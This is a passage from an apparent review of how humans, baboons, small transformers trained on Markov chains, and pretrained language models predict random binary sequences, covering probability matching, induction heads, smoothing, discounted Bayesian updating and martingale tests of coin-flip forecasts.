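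Lo and colleagues had predicted this from an evolutionary argument. Suppose an action succeeds in 70% of seasons, and everyone who takes it in a bad season leaves no offspring. If the whole population always takes it, the first bad season wipes them out, so a population whose members mix their choices lasts longer. If failure only halves the number of offspring, always taking the better action is best for the population too. Saldana and colleagues object that the argument doesn't explain why young children and other primates maximize more than adult humans do.

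### Baboons, pigeons, rats and fish

Saldana and colleagues also ran their shape task with twenty Guinea baboons, which lived in a group and could visit the touchscreen booths whenever they liked. Each correct choice earned a pellet of dry wheat. In the first 240 trials with a 70% shape, the baboons' choices resembled matching, but by the second 240 they had switched to maximizing. After 2,400 trials, all twenty were maximizing, with two shapes and with three. The extra trials can't explain the difference from humans, since only a third of the people were maximizing at the end of 480 trials with two shapes.

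The procedure affected the baboons' choices far more than the people's. When the baboons too could correct a wrong choice and still get the pellet, only two of the thirteen that completed this version maximized. Most of the other eleven touched the same part of the screen each time, and all eleven seemed to choose at random when judged by shape. (Similarly, the language model Gemma 4 always picked the action listed first in Foster's symmetric game.) Saldana and colleagues conclude that searching for patterns takes the most effort, maximizing takes less, and touching one spot takes the least. However, all the baboons did the correction version second, so their earlier training may have affected the result.

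Summaries of the older animal experiments contradict one another. According to Saldana and colleagues, monkeys and rats tend to maximize, while pigeons, fish and cockroaches match. Feher da Silva and Baldo instead list pigeons and fish among the maximizers. Lo and colleagues list ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates as matchers.

Procedures may explain much of this. Animals maximize less when they can correct their mistakes, and in experiments with monkeys this difference appeared only after about 2,000 trials, so a shorter experiment could miss it. Definitions also differ. Lo and colleagues treat probability matching as the same thing as Herrnstein's matching law, under which animals divide their responses between options in proportion to the rewards they have received from each. Evidence for that law is not always evidence against maximizing, because an animal that always chose the 70%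 option would get all its rewards from that option and so would also fit the law.

### Expecting a reversal or a streak

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that an outcome becomes less likely after a run of it, so that tails is "due" after several heads. The hot-hand belief is that a streak will continue. *Failing Despite Knowing* (Uatkán, Ruzsa and Faragó, 2025) describes the expectation of reversal as a common finding, though one that comes mostly from events with even odds.

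In *Reliance on small samples, the wavy recency effect, and similarity-based learning*, Plonsky and colleagues report a similar effect with very uneven odds. They gave people a hundred choices between a safe option that always paid nothing and a risky one that won 90% of the time and lost 10%. For several trials after a loss, people chose the risky option more often than usual, and later they chose it less often than usual. They may have thought another loss was unlikely so soon, and then begun to feel that one was due.

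Plonsky and colleagues favored pattern search as the explanation, using a model that compares the last fourteen outcomes with earlier stretches. Feher da Silva and colleagues doubt this, because fourteen outcomes can form 16,384 different sequences and participants saw only a hundred trials. In the first hundred trials of their own experiment, participants chose the more common side increasingly often for three trials after the ball appeared on the rarer side, then less often on the fourth. An outcome with probability 0.3 would return at about that point if it came at regular intervals.

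By the last hundred trials, the same participants showed the opposite pattern. For two trials after the ball appeared on the rarer side, they predicted that side more often than usual, as someone who expects streaks would. Overall, 65% of their guesses repeated the last outcome, not much more than the 61% expected from someone who chose the more common side 77% of the time and ignored the last outcome. A person following the win-stay, lose-shift rule would always repeat the last outcome. Gaissmaier and Schooler attributed this rule to more than 30% of participants in one experiment and more than half in another, while Feher da Silva and colleagues estimate that at most about 15% of theirs could have used it.

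### What to look for in a model

Choice rates are the easiest results to compare between people, baboons and language models, but they are more informative when measured at several probabilities than at one. For outcomes with probabilities of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the learning model that Feher da Silva and colleagues fitted to people predicts that they will choose the outcome 65%, 76%, 85% and 90% of the time after 1,000 trials. A maximizer would choose it at or near 100% of the time in every case.

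A test for dependence on recent outcomes needs a baseline, because a predictor that ignores the last outcome will still sometimes repeat it. On a 70/30 sequence, such a predictor, naming the more common outcome a fraction q of the time, will repeat the last outcome on 0.3 + 0.4q of trials. Only a departure from that rate suggests copying or an expectation of reversal. It also helps to check several trials back, because people's choices dipped on the fourth trial after a rare outcome.

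For a language model with fixed weights, the closest thing to practice is a longer record of outcomes in the prompt. If its choices move towards maximizing as the record grows, its early mixing may have come from uncertainty about which outcome is more common. If its choices level off before maximizing, as people's often do, the mixing more likely comes from recency or from randomness in the choice itself.

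A sequence with a real pattern can distinguish habits that look the same on a random sequence. On the repeating string 001010001100, always predicting 0 is right 67% of the time, guessing at random in the string's proportions is right 56% of the time, and repeating the last outcome is right 50% of the time. A predictor that uses the last five outcomes can reach 100%. If a model matches on random sequences and approaches 100% on this string, it resembles the people who searched for patterns in Gaissmaier and Schooler's experiments. If it stays near 56%, it is mixing its answers without learning the pattern.

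## What do transformers trained on random sequences learn to compute?

People have seen a lifetime of other sequences before they start a guessing task, so psychologists can't know exactly what prior they bring to it. Researchers can control what a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, has seen. They start from random weights and train it only on sequences from sources they choose, usually with new parameters for each sequence. They then know the prior exactly and can calculate the best possible forecast at every step.

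Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer transformer on coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. After eight heads in ten flips, an ideal learner whose prior covers only the two biases gives heads a probability of almost exactly 0.80, while one whose prior covers the whole range gives 0.75. Each transformer closely followed the ideal learner for its own prior at every bias and sequence length tested. On coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the narrower prior should save 2.290 bits of log loss over 256 predictions, and the transformer that had learned it saved 2.293.

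This also limits how much streaks can have affected these models' forecasts. When the test coins come from the same prior as the training coins, a model's average extra loss equals the average divergence between its forecasts and the ideal ones. The ideal forecasts depend only on the counts of heads and tails, so the order of the flips can't have much effect on the forecasts of a model with almost no extra loss.

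But these two models were trained only on coin flips, so using the order of earlier flips never helped them predict the next one. A model that has learned to use order is a harder test, because it might keep using order even where it doesn't help.

### How an induction head works

To predict a first-order chain, a model has to find where the current symbol occurred earlier and see what came next. Transformers do this with a two-step circuit called an induction head, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) found that this circuit forms in two-layer transformers trained on random chains with two or three symbols.

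The circuit is made of attention heads. At each position in the sequence, an attention head computes a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to one and can depend on how far back a position is and what it contains.

Take the ten flips from before, HHHHHTTHHH:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
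| Flip | H | H | H | H | H | T | T | H | H | H |
| Copied by the first layer | none | H | H | H | H | H | T | T | H | H |
| Copy matches the current flip (H) | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

In the first layer, each position puts nearly all its attention on the position just before it and copies the symbol there. For example, position 6 holds a T and now also carries the H from position 5. In the second layer, the last position, which holds an H, divides its attention equally among the positions where the copied symbol is also H, which are positions 2 to 6, 9 and 10. The flips at those positions are H, H, H, H, T, H and H, so their average is 6/7 heads, which is the raw first-order estimate.

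Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head because it averages over every match. An attention head that retrieved only what followed the most recent match would predict heads with certainty here, based on one flip. By the end of training, their models' attention fitted the two-step description, and their loss was close to the ideal learner's.

### The order of learning

The models learned this in stages. At first they gave every symbol the same probability. They soon began to predict from how often each symbol had appeared in the sequence, as if it came from a biased coin. The loss then barely improved for a long time, until it suddenly dropped close to the ideal as the models switched to transition frequencies. For second-order chains, Edelman and colleagues used three attention heads per layer, and the loss plateaued once more before the models used the last two symbols.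 A one-layer model never made the sudden switch.

A half-trained model therefore makes the opposite mistake from a pattern-hunter, because it treats a real chain as if it were a series of coin flips. This simple solution, predicting from overall frequencies, may even delay the better one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where the overall frequencies were no help, the long plateau disappeared and the models learned faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

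In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) explain that the switch is so abrupt because each half of the circuit is of little use without the other. Copying the previous symbol barely lowers the loss until the second layer matches on the copies, and the second layer has little to match on until the first layer makes them. In a simplified transformer, the researchers tracked the strength of each half with a single number. Both numbers grew slowly at first, driven by weak statistical regularities in the data. Once both were large enough, the loss fell steeply.

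One of those regularities is that a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the symbol it was on two steps earlier, so training pushes the first layer slightly toward attending to the previous symbol. When Gibson and colleagues removed this regularity from the data, previous-symbol attention grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, because its growth now depended only on the progress of the other half.

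The simplified network also had a path from input to output that repeated the last symbol. Repetition is a bad guess on average across these random chains, and training quickly reduced the weight on that path to zero. People who follow the win-stay, lose-shift rule make the same predictions as this path.

### How many layers does a longer memory need?

For a chain of order k, the circuit has to match the last k symbols. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (Ekbote, Makkuva and colleagues, 2025) reviews what earlier work proved about how large a network this requires. Sanford and colleagues showed that even for order 1, a one-layer transformer must be exponentially wider than a two-layer one. Nichani and colleagues built a two-layer solution for order k, but it needed k attention heads, one to copy each of the last k symbols. Rajaraman and colleagues then showed that three layers with one head each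 are enough for any order.

Ekbote and colleagues proved that two layers with one head each are enough. In their construction, the first layer packs the k symbols before each position into a single vector, weighting them by powers of three so that different contexts give different vectors. The second layer needs to compare these with a vector for the latest k symbols, including the current one. Earlier constructions used an extra head or layer to compute that vector. Here, the small feed-forward network between the two attention layers computes it by removing the oldest symbol from the packed vector, adding the current one, and rescaling the result. The vectors don't have to get longer as k grows, but the network must store its weights with more precision.

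A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Ekbote and colleagues' proof that it does covers only first-order chains and a simplified network, although a model they trained on third-order chains did develop attention patterns like those in the construction. But when Edelman and colleagues trained single-head models on second-order chains, the models never learned more than first-order frequencies, possibly because they had no feed-forward networks.

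### Exact matches and near matches

All these constructions count only exact matches, so, like any raw count, they are unreliable when the sample is small. Transformers trained on chains do better, and *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) explains how.

An attention head first gives each position a score. It then exponentiates the scores and divides by their total to get the weights. Suppose the score of an earlier position goes up by β for each of the k preceding symbols that agrees with the corresponding symbol in the current context. Each agreement then multiplies that position's weight by w = e^β, so a position with j agreements has weight w^j. For an alphabet of V symbols, the forecast for a symbol m is

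P(m) = (c/V + total weight of the positions that hold m) / (c + total weight of all positions).

The constant c comes from the beginning-of-sequence token, a marker that many models place before the first symbol, and c is zero without it. In D'Angelo and colleagues' construction, the marker gets the same score in every sequence and its content is neutral between the symbols, so it adds c/V to each symbol.

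Suppose the eleventh flip is tails, which makes the sequence HHHHHTTHHHT, and let k be 2. The current context is HT. Nine positions have two flips before them:

- One follows an exact match, HT, and holds tails.
- Seven follow a context that agrees with HT in one place. Five of them hold heads and two hold tails.
- One follows TH, which agrees in neither place, and holds heads.

With no marker, the forecast for heads is (5w + 1) / (w² + 7w + 1).

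| Factor per matching flip, w | Weight of the exact match | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.05 |
| no limit | all of it | 0.00 |

At w = 1, all nine positions count equally, and the forecast is the share of heads among them. As w grows, the predicted probability of tails approaches 1, based on the one time that HT occurred before. The same circuit can therefore estimate a coin's bias or extrapolate from a chance pattern, depending on the size of its attention weights.

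The best setting depends on the amount of data. For chains in which every context has its own random probabilities, D'Angelo and colleagues give an approximate formula for the value of β that matches add-α smoothing. With two symbols, k = 2 and α = 1, the formula gives w ≈ 5.8 for eleven flips, which gives heads a probability of 0.40 in the example. For a thousand flips, it gives w ≈ 500. There are then enough exact matches for the circuit to use them almost exclusively.

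The marker can also produce the same caution. If w is very large and c grows with it, staying at αV times the weight of an exact match, the near matches stop affecting the prediction and the formula becomes add-α smoothing. With α = 1, heads gets probability 1/3 in the example instead of zero, even though the circuit attends only to the exact match and the marker.

When near matches count too, the circuit works more like Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a classical method that mixes the raw estimates from contexts of every length in fixed proportions. D'Angelo and colleagues show that their formula is also such a mixture, but its proportions depend on the sequence. In the example with w = 10, the exact two-flip match gets 47% of the weight, matches on a single flip get 47%, and the overall share of heads gets 5%. If HT had never occurred, all the weight would go to the other two, so the circuit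 backs off without a separate rule. It also uses contexts that match only on the older flip, which Jelinek–Mercer smoothing ignores.

To see whether training produces this estimator, D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on second-order chains with five symbols. In one set, the probabilities after each context were unrelated to those after any other, so add-one smoothing was ideal. Models with a marker divided their attention between exact matches and the marker, and their forecasts were nearly ideal. Models without a marker gave some attention to near matches and also came close to ideal. The near matches contained no information about the current context, but they helped because, on average, they pulled the forecast away from extremes, much as imaginary observations do. Plain counting was much worse on short sequences.

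In the other set, contexts that shared their latest symbol had similar probabilities, so near matches were informative. There the models spread attention over near matches even when they had a marker, and they beat add-α smoothing at every value of α tested. They also gave more weight to a match on the latest symbol than to a match on the older one, which fits the way the researchers generated the chains. A hand-built circuit with only two trainable numbers, one β for each position, did as well as transformers whose weights were all trainable.

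D'Angelo and colleagues showed that training can make an induction head rely less on small counts. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned the same circuit as the simplified ones. They compared the models only with plain counting and add-α smoothing, so the experiment doesn't show that a transformer predicts better than a well-tuned Jelinek–Mercer mixture.

### What if the order carries no information?

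Smoothing reduces the effect of a false pattern, but a model might also learn to ignore the longer context when a shorter one is enough. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Occam's Razor* by training transformers on a mixture of first-order and third-order chains. A third-order chain can reproduce any first-order chain, so the models could have used third-order frequencies for every sequence, but they used them only on third-order sequences and used first-order frequencies on first-order ones.

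An ideal learner with the same training would do this too, because it would penalize the longer model for its extra parameters. In the approximation that Deora and colleagues use, the penalty for a sequence of 300 binary symbols is about 5.7 units of log-likelihood for a first-order chain and about 22.8 for a third-order chain. The third-order chain's six extra parameters would improve the fit by only about 3 units by chance.

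Deora and colleagues then trained models only on third-order chains. These models still used third-order frequencies when given a first-order sequence. Models trained only on second-order chains also didn't switch to first-order frequencies. This is the clearest evidence that the preference for simple explanations comes from the training data, since the same kind of transformer had or lacked it depending on which chains it was trained on. Even the models with mixed training were roughly limited to the orders they had seen in training. They used third-order frequencies on fourth-order sequences, and didn't settle on either first-order or third-order frequencies on second-order sequences.

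Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on 64-symbol sequences in which one overall distribution influenced what followed every symbol. How strongly each symbol depended on the previous one varied from sequence to sequence. In one training sequence out of nine, the symbols were independent, which is close to the simplest case, a series of coin flips. The researchers trained one four-layer model on the original sequences and a second on shuffled copies, from which it could learn frequencies but nothing about order.

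On independent symbols, the model that had learned about order did worse than the model that hadn't at every length they measured. An ideal learner with the same prior also does worse there, because it can't immediately rule out a dependence. On sequences with real dependence, the model that had learned about order did better. In one such setting, after 64 symbols, knowledge of order saved the transformer 0.263 bits per prediction and the ideal learner 0.262. By 1,024 symbols, the transformer's saving had grown to 0.91 bits. So these models responded to chance orderings in random data, but about as much as their training justified.

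They also used evidence from one context to make predictions in another only where that was useful. When a symbol appeared for the first time, the larger models predicted the next symbol from what had followed other symbols, and came within 0.015 bits of the ideal learner. Where the training sequences had no common distribution to draw on, the model gave all 64 symbols nearly equal probability, as it should.

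Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sources that never changed, then tested them on sequences whose transition probabilities changed after 256 symbols. An ideal learner with the same training would not discount old observations, so it would adapt slowly. The transformers' losses jumped and recovered along with the ideal learner's. This suggests that transformers don't automatically discount old observations, though doing so would improve the predictions of a model trained on changing sources.

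### Estimating a chain or recognizing it

Most of the models described so far were trained on a practically unlimited supply of new chains. With a limited supply, a transformer can do well in training without learning to estimate anything. It can store the chains in its weights and use the prompt only to identify which chain generated it.

In *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025) trained transformers of various sizes on between one and 10,000 Markov chains with 30 symbols, and tested them on new chains. When there were few training chains, the larger models memorized them, and their loss on new chains rose. When there were many, the smallest models could neither memorize the chains nor estimate transition probabilities from the context. Models that were large enough and saw enough chains switched abruptly to estimating these probabilities, and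 developed induction heads.

The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the number of separate sources. Lepage and colleagues also trained models on a single chain but randomly relabelled its 30 symbols for each sequence, which made memorized transitions useless. These models did about as well on new chains as models trained on a new chain every time.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, describe four strategies. A model can recognize a stored chain or estimate a new one, and it can do either from the overall frequencies of the symbols or from the transitions between them. They test whether a model uses transitions by shuffling the sequence. With two-layer models and ten symbols, estimation from transitions became the main strategy at about 64 training chains, but models didn't always keep using it.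 With 128 chains, a model learned to estimate after about 600 training steps, then gradually got worse on new chains as it went back to relying on stored ones.

In a similar setting, Gibson and colleagues put the lower threshold at about 94 chains and estimated an upper one at about 7,000. Between these thresholds, a model first learns to estimate and eventually memorizes. Above the upper threshold, it apparently can't store the chains reliably, so it keeps estimating. The exact numbers are specific to these small networks.

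The lower threshold seems to depend on which of two circuits forms faster during training. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the growth of the induction head, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. With 94 chains, right at the threshold, they trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some learned to estimate early, while others still hadn't after 50,000 steps.

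Unlike an induction head, the memorizing circuit uses its second layer to average information about neighbouring pairs over the whole sequence into a single vector that identifies the chain. Gibson and colleagues took this vector from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model was processing a sequence from another chain. The model then predicted using the first chain's transition probabilities.

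Such a model can predict an unfamiliar coin badly without hunting for patterns. It uses the flips to infer which of its stored sources produced them. If the true source isn't stored, a longer sequence can make the predictions worse, because the model becomes more confident in the wrong source.

A model that does estimate probabilities still relies on a prior learned in training. Lepage and colleagues trained models on chains with very uneven probabilities, so only a few symbols were likely to follow any given one. The prior for these chains corresponds to α = 0.1 in add-α smoothing. If there are two symbols and tails has followed HT once, an ideal learner with this prior gives tails a 92% chance of following HT again, compared with 67% at α = 1. Their standard models did very well on chains like those in training, but their error grew considerably on chains with more even probabilities. A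 model trained this way would look like a pattern-hunter on coin flips, although its forecasts would be nearly ideal for the kind of sequences it had trained on.

### From random chains to text

These experiments show that a transformer can learn not to base its predictions on streaks when its training data favor ignoring them. It can smooth small counts, drop a longer context that doesn't improve prediction, and give old observations as much weight as new ones. It can also fail to do any of these, depending on its training.

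The prior a model learns from text is much harder to identify, because nobody chose it. Some of what the model learns probably encourages exact matching. When the start of an unusual name or phrase reappears in a document, the rest very often follows, so a single earlier match deserves a lot of weight. Giving one match that much weight would work poorly on a list of coin flips. But text also includes descriptions of coins and chance, so a model could learn that flips are independent. Small models trained on chains don't have such descriptions to learn from, because nothing in their sequences says where they came from.

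Feder and Urbanke add that if training data aren't fresh draws from a stable family of sources, there is no well-defined ideal learner for a model to resemble. Their transformers had at most 26 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model has. They also point out that a model can have the same loss as an ideal learner without doing the same calculation.

They do suggest predictions about language models, though. One is that when text is unlike a model's training data, the model's wrong assumptions should keep causing errors in its predictions, however long the prompt. Researchers can test this with coins by giving a pretrained model more and more flips and checking whether its predicted probability of heads settles on the coin's actual bias.

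## Do pretrained language models estimate the bias of a coin correctly?

Given enough flips, most of the pretrained models tested move towards the coin's actual bias. But they start out giving heads a higher probability than tails, and their final estimates often differ noticeably from an ideal learner's. Much of the evidence comes from Gupta and colleagues, who read token probabilities from open models with up to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B.

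### Before the first flip

The simplest prompts contained no previous flips. Gupta and colleagues wrote 50 of them, such as "The coin flip resulted in", and averaged the results because small changes in wording can affect the answer. Every model favoured heads, perhaps because "tails" is less common in their training text. That would also explain why some models need two tokens for "tails".

The researchers then stated the bias in the prompt, with sentences like "When I flip coins, they land on heads 20% of the time." Base models mostly gave heads a probability of about 60 to 80%, whatever the stated bias. A model that always gives heads 70% looks perfectly calibrated on a 70/30 coin, but it is off by 50 points when the stated chance of heads is 20%. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mostly when the stated chance of heads was 100% or 0%.

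Li and colleagues suggest why a plain statement has so little effect. They told models that a source had put the probability of heads at some value, then either had them continue with the next outcome or asked how many heads to expect in a hundred tosses. In the three smallest models, the answers to the question followed the stated value, with slopes between 0.5 and 1.0. But in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three, the probability of heads as the next outcome barely changed with the stated value, with a slope of 0.01. So a model can repeat a stated bias when asked and still not use it to continue a sequence.

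### What example flips add

Gupta and colleagues also gave the models flips from a biased coin, written as "I flipped a coin and it landed on heads, then on tails", and so on. They measured error by total variation distance, which for two outcomes is the gap between the probability the model gives to heads and the coin's actual bias.

Three example flips reduced the error considerably. More flips reduced it further, but some error remained after 100. Even an ideal learner would have some error after 100 flips, since the share of heads from a 75% coin typically differs from 75% by about four percentage points. The researchers nevertheless concluded that the models hadn't fully captured the bias.

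Larger models did not estimate the coin's bias more accurately. In Pythia, a family of base models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, size had little effect on the starting tilt. When the coin landed heads 20% of the time, the largest model mostly made larger errors than the smaller ones, even when the prompt included example flips.

Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to the models' priors and think that the models update on new flips roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Their next experiment complicates this explanation.

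### A memory of a few flips

They gave the models a sequence of 100 flips, in which the chance of heads was 75% for the first 50 flips and 25% for the rest, and read the forecast after each flip. They then looked for a simple learner that would make the same forecasts. This learner keeps two running counts, α for heads and β for tails, and forecasts heads with probability α/(α + β). When a flip comes up heads, it updates the counts like this:

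α ← γα + 1  and  β ← γβ

After tails, β gets the extra 1 instead. This γ is the same recency discount as before, except that it now also shrinks the learner's starting counts. The fitted γ was 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.47 for its instruction-tuned version.

Over many flips, the sum of α and β approaches 1/(1 − γ), a rough measure of the model's memory. This is 8.4 flips for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 flips for the instruction-tuned version.

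Suppose the total has reached this limit and the two counts are equal, so the forecast is 50%. Three heads in a row then leave the total unchanged but multiply β by γ³, so the forecast for heads becomes 1 − γ³/2.

| Model | Fitted γ | Memory in flips | Forecast after three heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 94% |
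| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 84% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 | 62% |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 | 66% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 | 98% |

After 50 evenly split flips, a short streak would move an ideal learner's estimate from 50% to only 53%. If the fitted values describe how these models treat any coin, most of them react far too strongly to a short streak.

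Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally lowers γ. It did so in Llama and Gemma, but in Mistral it raised γ from 0.69 to 0.91. Three pairs of models are only weak evidence of a general effect.

The fitted values are also hard to reconcile with the idea that starting beliefs cause most of the error. At γ = 0.88, the starting counts keep about 2% of their weight after 30 flips and practically none after 100, so by then any initial tilt towards heads has almost no effect on the forecasts. The discount would still cause errors, however long the sequence. On a coin that always has a 75% chance of heads, forecasts would typically miss by about 11 percentage points at γ = 0.88 and about 26 at γ = 0.47.

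But the coin in this experiment changed halfway through. After all 100 flips, a learner with γ = 1 would estimate the chance of heads at about 50%, when it was actually 25%. Discounting old flips was therefore the right response. A model that discounted them only once the flips began to look different would also get a fitted γ below 1, so a single γ for the whole sequence can't distinguish such a model from one that always discounts old flips.

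Results from a coin whose bias doesn't change suggest that the habit is much weaker. Li and colleagues gave nine instruction-tuned models records of 64 flips, followed by 16 new flips of the same coin. They worked out how many new flips the old ones were worth from how strongly the final forecasts depended on each set of flips. The 64 old flips were worth between 20 and 53 new ones for the nine models, compared with 64 for an ideal learner.

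A learner with γ = 0.88 would give those 64 flips only as much weight as 2.4 new ones, and a learner with γ = 0.47 would give them almost none. If a constant discount explained all of the loss that Li and colleagues found, γ would have to be between about 0.967 and 0.995. Both studies tested the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, so the difference can't come only from the choice of models. The comparison is rough, because the new flips were on a separate line of the prompt, and the estimates for the three largest models came from their written answers instead of token probabilities. Still, the values in the table probably reflect the changing coin, or the wording of the prompts, more than a fixed memory span.

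In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) extended the fitting to dice and to draws from a bell curve, using base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B. They too found γ below 1 in every case, but they changed the source after 50 of 100 observations, so their results leave the same question open.

The two papers differ on whether attention explains how well a model updates. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's total attention to a group of flips and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation in Llama-3.1-8B on the die task. When the last layer gave more attention to past rolls, the model's forecasts were closer to the discounted learner's (the correlation between attention and the size of the difference was −0.85). But they measured this correlation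 across successive steps of a single sequence. If attention to past rolls and the steadiness of forecasts both increase as rolls accumulate, the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

### One flip per message

*BayesBench* tests how seven instruction-tuned models predict coin flips when evidence arrives one piece at a time, as it often does in a chat. The models were Llama 3 with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion. Each model saw 100 flips, one per message, from coins that landed heads 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. After each flip, the user's message gave the running totals, so the models didn't need to count, and asked for a prediction. The researchers read the probabilities of the answers A and B and compared the one for heads with an ideal learner's forecast.

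As the models saw more flips, their forecasts for the three coins moved apart in the right order, and more clearly in larger models. But small models' forecasts often stayed too close to 50%, while large models' forecasts often went too far towards 0 or 100%. Llama 8B's average errors on the three coins were 6.6, 12.1 and 24.9 percentage points.

The large models' overconfidence may be weak evidence about how well they estimate the coin's bias. The prompt asked them to predict the next flip, and if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best prediction is always heads. An instruction-tuned model could therefore estimate the bias perfectly and still give nearly all of its probability to the letter for heads, which *BayesBench* would count as an error. This explanation fits the small models' errors less well, because forecasts near 50% match neither the coin's bias nor the best prediction.

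Some of the error came from how the researchers presented the flips. They also gave the models the whole sequence in a single message, which changed the forecasts most in the smallest models and less in larger ones, which remained poorly calibrated. For Qwen 3B, which showed the largest difference, the researchers varied the number of flips per message and averaged the error over the three coins.

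| Flips per message | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 26.4 |
| 2 | 18.2 |
| 5 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 15.3 |
| 25 | 17.7 |
| 50 | 21.5 |
| 100 | 18.2 |

Always answering 50% would give an average error of about 17 percentage points on these coins. Qwen 3B did slightly better than that with five or ten flips per message, and much worse with one.

### Are the forecasts consistent with each other?

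All of these experiments compare a model with one particular ideal learner, usually one with a uniform prior. A model could fail this comparison just because it has a different prior. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked for a test that a Bayesian learner with any prior would pass.

Suppose a learner has seen eight heads in ten flips and forecasts heads with probability 0.75. She now makes up an eleventh flip from her own forecast and adds it to the record. If she made up a head, her next forecast is 10/13, and if she made up a tail, it is 9/13. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is

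0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13 = 0.75.

Her forecast can go up or down after a particular made-up flip, but on average it must stay the same, because she has learned nothing about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. If a model's forecasts drift as it adds its own flips to the record, it is treating its own output as evidence about the coin, which Falck and colleagues call introspective hallucination.

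In their example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have reported their results, and the company has a language model fill in the other 50 to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the model's forecasts drift, its prediction for a patient depends on whether it fills in that patient's result first or last.

Order-invariance is a stricter requirement. It means that the model gives the same probability to a set of outcomes in any order. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, a predictor that does this for sequences of every length behaves exactly like a Bayesian learner with some prior over the coin's bias. Any predictor that meets this requirement also has the martingale property, but the reverse isn't true. The discounted learner shows why. If it currently forecasts heads with probability p and makes up its next flip accordingly, its expected new forecast is

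(γα + p) / (γ(α + β) + 1).

This equals p because α = p(α + β), so the discounted learner has the martingale property at any γ, even though it gives recent flips extra weight. A model that fails the martingale test can't be a Bayesian learner, but a model with a short memory can still pass it.

Falck and colleagues told the models that the tosses were independent, with the same unknown probability throughout. They showed the models 20, 50 or 100 flips from coins with biases of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and had the models generate 200 continuations in each case. They compared the share of heads in the first and second halves of the continuations, and checked whether a generated flip's relationship to the next flip differed from its relationship to later flips. A model failed if its result fell outside the range that contained almost all of a simulated Bayesian learner's results.

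Most models passed when they generated 25 flips after 50 real ones, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were common when they generated 100. When Llama 2 and Mistral generated 1,000 flips after 100 real ones, the drift was worse and consistently in the same direction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generally did worst across the experiments. They were also the only instruction-tuned models, so Falck and colleagues suspect that the tuning is the cause, though the evidence is only suggestive.

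A model can be nearly Bayesian when predicting the next flip and still fail over a continuation of 100 flips because, as Falck and colleagues point out, even a small chance of going wrong at each step adds up. With a 1% chance per flip, a model would go wrong somewhere in 22% of continuations of 25 flips and in 63% of continuations of 100.

They also examined how much the models' continuations varied. A learner who has seen more real flips should be surer of the bias, so the share of heads should vary less across her made-up continuations. In Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, this variation shrank too slowly as the number of real flips grew. GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after only a few flips. GPT-3 and Mistral were closer to the ideal rate.

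On ordinary questions, the drift can come at the start instead. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. The drift may have come early because these prompts began with no answers, while the coin prompts began with at least 20 real flips. When Kim and colleagues started the prompt with five of the model's independently sampled answers, most of the early drift disappeared. They note that a settled average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property.

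### Bayesian on average

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that transformers are not exact Bayesian learners, because their forecasts depend on the order of the flips. They argue that what matters for prediction is how much this dependence raises log loss.

Suppose the ideal forecast is 0.75, and a model forecasts 0.65 for one order of the flips and 0.85 for another. The average of the two forecasts is exactly right, but using only one of the orders gives an expected loss about 0.04 bits above the ideal learner's. (A bit is the unit of log loss in base 2, and a forecast of 0.5 for a fair coin has a loss of exactly one bit.) Chlon and colleagues prove that the extra loss from using a single order is always the sum of the loss due to error in the averaged forecast and the loss due to order sensitivity, which is never negative.

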